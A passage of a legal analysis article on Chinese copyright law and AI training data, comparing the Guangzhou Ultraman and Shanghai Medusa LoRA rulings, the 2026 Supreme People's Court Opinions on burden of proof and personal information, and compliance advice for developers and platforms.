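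The Shandong article favours reasonable use over the theory of non-expressive use, which it regards as all-or-nothing. A court applying reasonable use can adjust to different technologies and situations. The article also considers the application of Article 24 to AI uncertain, so it calls for legislation or a judicial interpretation to settle whether the exception applies and how far it extends.

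A judicial interpretation would be quicker, but would run into the same difficulty as the 2011 document, because item 13 requires a law or an administrative regulation. Amending the Regulations for the Implementation of the Copyright Law would meet that requirement without revising the law itself. Li An has drafted a clause that could be added to the regulations. It would permit copying and compiling published works by "non-specific authors" to develop a computer system's expressive ability, unless the owner has declared otherwise in a suitable way. Liu Xiaochun, who directs a research centre on internet law at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, also suggests amending either the law or the regulations, 时 reports. If a use occurs solely within training and is not aimed at particular works, Liu would treat it either as outside copyright or as a listed exception. Both proposals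 would help developers of base models, but not someone who sets out to train an Ultraman LoRA.

Rights holders want a different rule. Zhang Hongbo, who heads the China Written Works Copyright Society, told 时 that companies training AI commercially should get permission beforehand and pay reasonable fees. Because so many works are involved, Zhang proposes blanket licences from collective management organisations, which license works on behalf of many owners. Li Mingxuan expects such schemes to pay owners very little and cost more to run than an exception.

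## What later courts and rules say about training data

Chinese law has no statutory exception for training, so courts have decided disputes about AI pictures under the existing rules. Courts in Guangzhou and Shanghai reasoned differently from the court in Hangzhou.

### The Guangzhou Ultraman case

The Guangzhou Internet Court held the operator of an image website directly liable on 8 February 2024, seven months before the Hangzhou judgment. According to 蔡 and 邱, the court found that the pictures infringed the reproduction right by copying all or part of Ultraman's original expression, and the adaptation right by adding new features to it.

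The court assessed the operator's duty of care using the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, government rules from 2023. The operator had no complaints channel, did not warn users against infringing copyright and did not label the pictures as AI-generated. The court ordered it to add keyword filters and other technical measures, and to pay RMB 10,000.

The court did not assess training because the operator had not trained the model and comparing the pictures with the character was enough to decide the case. This approach helps copyright owners who have a similar picture to show, but it gives developers no guidance on which works they may train on.

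### The Shanghai Medusa case

The Shanghai case is much closer to the Hangzhou one. It concerns Medusa, a character in the Chinese fantasy series *Battle Through the Heavens*. A user surnamed Li took more than twenty screenshots of the character and used a platform's LoRA training service to train two LoRAs on them. Li published and sold the LoRAs, which let other users make pictures substantially similar to Medusa.

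This time the copyright owner sued both the user and the platform, and the courts considered the reproduction right. They therefore had to address whether training a LoRA copies the pictures, a question Xinchuanghua's claim had not raised in Hangzhou.

The Jinshan District People's Court held on 3 November 2025 that Li reproduced the character's original expression when extracting the source pictures and throughout the training, publication and use of the LoRA, according to *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, an English summary of the anonymised judgment. Li also infringed the network communication right by putting albums, short videos and other material online.

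The court rejected the adaptation right claim because Li had not contributed enough creative input for the LoRA or its pictures to count as new works. *如何认定AI模型生成平台的著作权侵权责任* (赵 and 阮, 2026), an article on the case by two authors at East China University of Political Science and Law, defends this view, arguing that a prompt is only an idea and that the same prompt can produce different pictures. The Guangzhou court had found adaptation where the user typed a single short request. The disagreement matters little in practice if the picture infringes the reproduction right anyway.

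Li appealed, and on 29 April 2026 the Shanghai Intellectual Property Court upheld the result but changed the reasoning on copying. In the passages that 蔡 and 邱 quote, the court described the reproduction right as in essence a right of "re-presentation" (*zaixian*), which lets the owner stop others from fixing a work in a new copy that can present it again, directly or indirectly. The court reasoned that a LoRA stores a low-rank statistical compression of its training pictures, not an encoding of the pictures themselves, so it will not necessarily reproduce them. In the court's view, infringement occurs only when the LoRA, at a user's prompt, generates something substantially similar to the work, because only then can other people encounter the work, which completes the copying.

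Li's LoRAs did generate such pictures, so Li still lost. But the reasoning gives other people who train models much of the protection that reasonable use would. If training does not copy a work in the legal sense, they do not need an exception from Article 24's closed list.

The Shanghai approach is also more lenient than the Hangzhou conditions in some situations. If someone trains an Ultraman LoRA that nobody ever runs, the aim of drawing Ultraman would probably rule out reasonable use under the Hangzhou conditions, but under the Shanghai approach there would be no infringing copy. If a developer's unlicensed training costs a publisher licence sales, but the model never produces anything resembling the publisher's books, that loss could count as unreasonable harm in Hangzhou but would be irrelevant in Shanghai, at least for the reproduction right.

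The reasoning is weaker for copies made before training. A screenshot is a picture that anyone can look at, and the Copyright Law expressly treats digitizing a work as reproduction. The trial court counted the extraction of the pictures as copying, and it is hard to see why the later behaviour of a LoRA should change that. The requirement that other people encounter the work is also hard to reconcile with Article 24's exception for personal study, which would hardly be needed if a copy that nobody else saw could never infringe.

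The ruling is therefore easier to defend if it covers only the trained weights and not the folder of source pictures. On that reading, a developer who stores a large library of works still needs a licence or an exception for it. 叶 and colleagues, who warned about the reproduction right the week before the appeal ruling, were concerned with such storage on servers as well as with training.

### Why the Medusa platform escaped liability

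Both Shanghai courts cleared the platform, which 蔡 and 邱 call Company H. It supplied a technical service and did not copy or spread the pictures itself. The same was true of Shuimu, so the results differed mainly because of how obvious the infringement was and what each company had done about it.

| | Shuimu (Hangzhou) | Company H (Shanghai) |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Ultraman, famous among the general public | Medusa, known mainly to fans of the series |
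| Checks before publication | User agreement stated that it would not review content | Reviewed LoRAs and blocked clearly illegal content |
| Complaints | No clear evidence of a prominent channel | Reporting function on the model's page |
| Response | Blocked Ultraman content after learning of the lawsuit | Promptly removed or blocked content after notice |

The name Medusa made the infringement harder to spot because, as 赵 and 阮 point out, it can also refer to the figure from Greek myth, a song or a kind of plant. The appeal court thought that deciding whether Li's pictures were substantially similar to the character took considerable judgment, so someone paying ordinary attention would not have noticed the infringement.

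赵 and 阮 go further, arguing that supplying computing power for training should not affect a platform's liability because computing power has substantial lawful uses. This is hard to reconcile with the Hangzhou ruling, which held Shuimu to a higher duty of care because it adapted models and earned income from users.

上观新闻's *AI侵权怎么判？金山发布白皮书* (2026) reports a simpler explanation that Tang Ruoyu, a judge at the Jinshan court, gave at a press conference on 13 November 2026: a platform that promptly removes infringing content after the copyright owner's notice need not pay compensation. That adequately describes Company H's position, but platforms cannot always wait for a notice. Shuimu was liable because it should have known about the infringement without one.

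### What the 2026 Opinions leave open

The Supreme People's Court deliberately did not choose between the Hangzhou and Shanghai approaches in its 2026 Opinions. Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, explained at the press conference on 7 September that views on unlicensed training differed widely and that understanding of the issue still had to deepen. 政知见's *最高法发布重要《意见》* (2026) reports the remarks. The Opinions also leave open whether AI-generated content can have copyright.

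Members of the court's research office, including its director Zhou Jiahai, published a commentary on the same day that sets out the disagreement. Yicai's *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (2026) summarizes it. One group wanted courts to treat training as reasonable use or to find directly that it does not infringe. The first option resembles the Hangzhou reasoning, and the second resembles the Shanghai appeal ruling. This group argued that:

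- training resembles human learning, does not affect the normal use of works and usually does not reproduce them;
- the works are so numerous, and their owners so scattered, that seeking permission from each owner would be extremely expensive and would hold back AI.

The other group replied that:

- a model can sometimes reproduce works it was trained on, or generate content that competes with them;
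- training varies too much for a single rule, since its nature and any commercial purpose affect how strongly the law should protect the works;
- the Copyright Law and its regulations leave no room for training among the permitted uses.

The comparison with human learning is not very convincing, because a developer normally has to copy a book to train a model on it, while a person can read it without copying it.

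The objection about the Copyright Law's wording is serious for the Hangzhou approach but does not affect the Shanghai one, which needs no exception. The point about variety counts against exempting all training, but it is compatible with conditions like the Hangzhou court's, which depend on the aim and effects of a particular use.

In the meantime, the drafters plan to guide courts through reference cases and answers on an official platform where judges submit legal questions, according to *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (姜, 2026), an article in the court system's newspaper. They would set a firmer rule once they had more experience. The Supreme People's Court's judicial committee, its highest decision-making body, approved the plan, and Article 22 of the Opinions tells courts to make full use of the national case database. A higher court can also take over a lower court's case if it raises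 a question that needs a rule, according to *以人为本智能向善* (刘, 2026), also in that newspaper.

A reference case about a developer that chose its own training data would be the most useful, but 蔡 and 邱 still could not point to such a ruling on 26 November 2026. They describe users as the source of the training material in all three Chinese cases, but in the Guangzhou case users supplied only prompts. The Guangzhou court could have ruled on a developer's choice of data only if the developer had been a defendant and the court had examined the training.

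### Who has to prove what

The Opinions do not decide whether training infringes, but Article 12 may make it easier for copyright owners to find out what a developer trained on. When AI-generated content infringes copyright, the article has courts divide responsibility between developers, providers and users by considering the type of service, the industry, the source of the training data, and each party's involvement, precautions and earnings.

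In 政知见's report, Li Jian described the order of proof. The owner first produces preliminary evidence that the AI system generated the content and that the content is substantially similar to the owner's work. A developer who denies infringement must then produce evidence of where the training data came from, how the training proceeded and how the model operates. If necessary, the developer must also support its account with scientific theory. The burden shifts because outsiders cannot obtain this evidence.

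In copying cases, Chinese courts usually look for access to the earlier work and substantial similarity. A developer might defend itself by showing that its model was not trained on the work, so any similarity is a coincidence. It needs records of the training data to show this convincingly, but those records may instead show that the work was included.

Article 12 applies once a copyright owner has shown a similar output and the developer has denied infringement. Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Yicai that the article amounts to compulsory disclosure and lets courts see inside the AI "black box". This is broadly right about litigation, but the article does not require developers to publish their training data. A developer without records presumably risks losing on the point it needed to prove.

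Article 12 does not directly contradict the Hangzhou conditions, which leave the owner to find evidence of an improper aim or of harm. Under Article 12, an owner who already has a similar output can use it to obtain information about training, which might reveal an improper aim. If the training files were almost entirely Ultraman pictures, for example, that would be hard to explain without such an aim. But an owner who objects only to the training, or to lost licence sales, has no similar output to use and must still find the evidence that the Hangzhou conditions require.

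The rule might have helped Xinchuanghua in Guangzhou, where it had similar pictures but no direct evidence of the model's training data. Its effect is uncertain even there, because Li Jian placed the duty to produce training evidence on developers. The defendant only provided access to somebody else's model and may have had no training records.

A user who knows or should know of an earlier work and uses AI to generate a substantially similar one infringes copyright, unless reasonable use or another excuse applies. Reasonable use therefore remains relevant to outputs, for example when a fan makes an Ultraman picture for private enjoyment.

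### Personal information is a separate question

Article 6 of the 2026 Opinions addresses training only for personal information. A developer who processes lawfully public personal information within a reasonable scope generally does not infringe the person's rights, unless the person has expressly refused. If the processing has a major effect on the person, the developer needs consent as the law provides. Courts decide whether the scope is reasonable by considering factors such as the purpose of the processing, the sensitivity of the information and what the person could reasonably have expected when making it public.

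The rule is easy to confuse with the copyright exception. *最高法AI新规给大模型训练开了口子* (游, 2026) says in its headline that the court has opened a gap for training large models, and a summary above the article uses the words *heli shiyong* ("reasonable use") for the use of public personal information. In the article, the intellectual property lawyer You Yunting writes only about personal information and notes that the law already contained the basic rule. Faces and voices remain a problem because the Personal Information Protection Law requires separate consent for sensitive biometric information. You Yunting thinks the court wanted to treat an ordinary photograph more leniently than a face scan used to identify someone, but could not openly override the statute.

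If an actor posts a portrait online, Article 6 may allow a developer to process the actor's personal information, but the photographer may still own the copyright. The actor's failure to object does not give the developer a copyright licence.

### Legal duties and lawyers' advice

Article 7 of the Interim Measures requires providers of generative AI services to use training data and base models from lawful sources, and not to infringe others' intellectual property rights in training. According to *AI训练能否直接使用公开互联网数据？* (朱 and 吕, 2026), many companies assume that they may train on whatever they can technically reach on the public internet. Article 7 does not support that assumption, because a publicly accessible picture can still be under copyright. Article 7 also does not settle whether unlicensed training is lawful, because it bans infringement without defining it.

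The same difficulty affects a draft policy on data rules for AI that the National Data Administration opened for comment on 26 November 2026. 财闻's *国家数据局* (2026) reports that the draft would bar AI companies from infringing others' copyright, privacy or trade secrets. It is not yet in force.

The 2026 Opinions also tell courts to protect developers' rights in data they obtained lawfully, for instance by collecting, buying or licensing it, as 人民网's *“说法”特别策划* (2026) explains. This helps a company whose dataset a competitor has taken, but it does not give the company permission to copy the works inside the dataset.

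Licensing is the safest course while the law is unsettled. Li Zonghui, a professor at Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, suggests several ways to do it in 上海证券报's *训练数据来源是判定AI侵权重要标尺* (2026), though these are advice, not legal requirements. Developers can sign agreements with collective management organisations, use material under open licences such as Creative Commons, or offer users better services in return for permission to train on their data. Li recommends collective licences especially for specialised models, whose training material often consists of copyrighted works from a narrow field. Permission from users is limited because a fan who uploads an Ultraman picture cannot license Tsuburaya's rights in the character, whatever the terms of the user agreement.

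Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires providers to explain the source, scale and type of their training data when regulators inspect them, and Article 12 of the Opinions can require similar evidence in court. Neither rule prescribes a particular filing system. A sensible record would show where each dataset came from, when and on what terms the developer obtained it, and which model versions used it. A LoRA platform could also record which uploaded pictures went into each published LoRA. This information would be much harder to assemble after a lawsuit has begun.

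**User uploads.** The Hangzhou court did not expect Shuimu to check every picture in advance, and the Shanghai ruling does not create a general duty to do so. Company H benefited from reviewing LoRAs before publication. Checking at that point is sensible because publication exposes the LoRA to other users, while private training may have a lawful purpose. A platform can check the name, cover and sample pictures without interpreting the weights.

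Another provision of the Opinions allows courts to excuse people who provide free open-source code modules and disclose their functions and safety risks. It is a poor fit for people who share LoRAs for free, because a LoRA consists of weights rather than code and its maker chose the character. The commentary that Yicai summarizes justifies the exemption partly by the provider's lack of control over what others do with the code. That reason is less persuasive when the file was made to draw a particular character, such as Medusa.

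The Guangzhou court's order to add keyword filters bound only that defendant, but filters are useful evidence of care in any dispute. They matter even more under the Shanghai reasoning, because a model that never produces a substantially similar work does not infringe the reproduction right through its outputs. Keyword filters are imprecise, though, because blocking "Medusa" would also block pictures of the mythical figure, and a user could still describe the character without naming her. A platform that knows of a particular infringing LoRA can remove it instead.

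Article 15 of the Interim Measures requires providers to set up an accessible complaints channel and respond promptly. But under Article 1197 of the Civil Code, a platform is jointly liable if it knew or should have known of a user's infringement and did not take the necessary measures, even if it received no notice. 姜 reports that the Supreme People's Court's judicial committee expressly kept this rule available against AI companies that ignore obvious infringement. A complaint form is therefore not enough when infringing pictures of a famous character appear on the platform's own homepage.

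The missing labels in the Guangzhou case would now also breach more detailed rules, in force since 1 September 2025. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reports that providers must label AI-generated content when they create it, distribution platforms must check uploaded files for embedded identifiers, and users must declare AI content when they publish it. A label does not excuse copyright infringement, though. Li Jian said that nobody escapes responsibility for a copied work merely because AI generated it.
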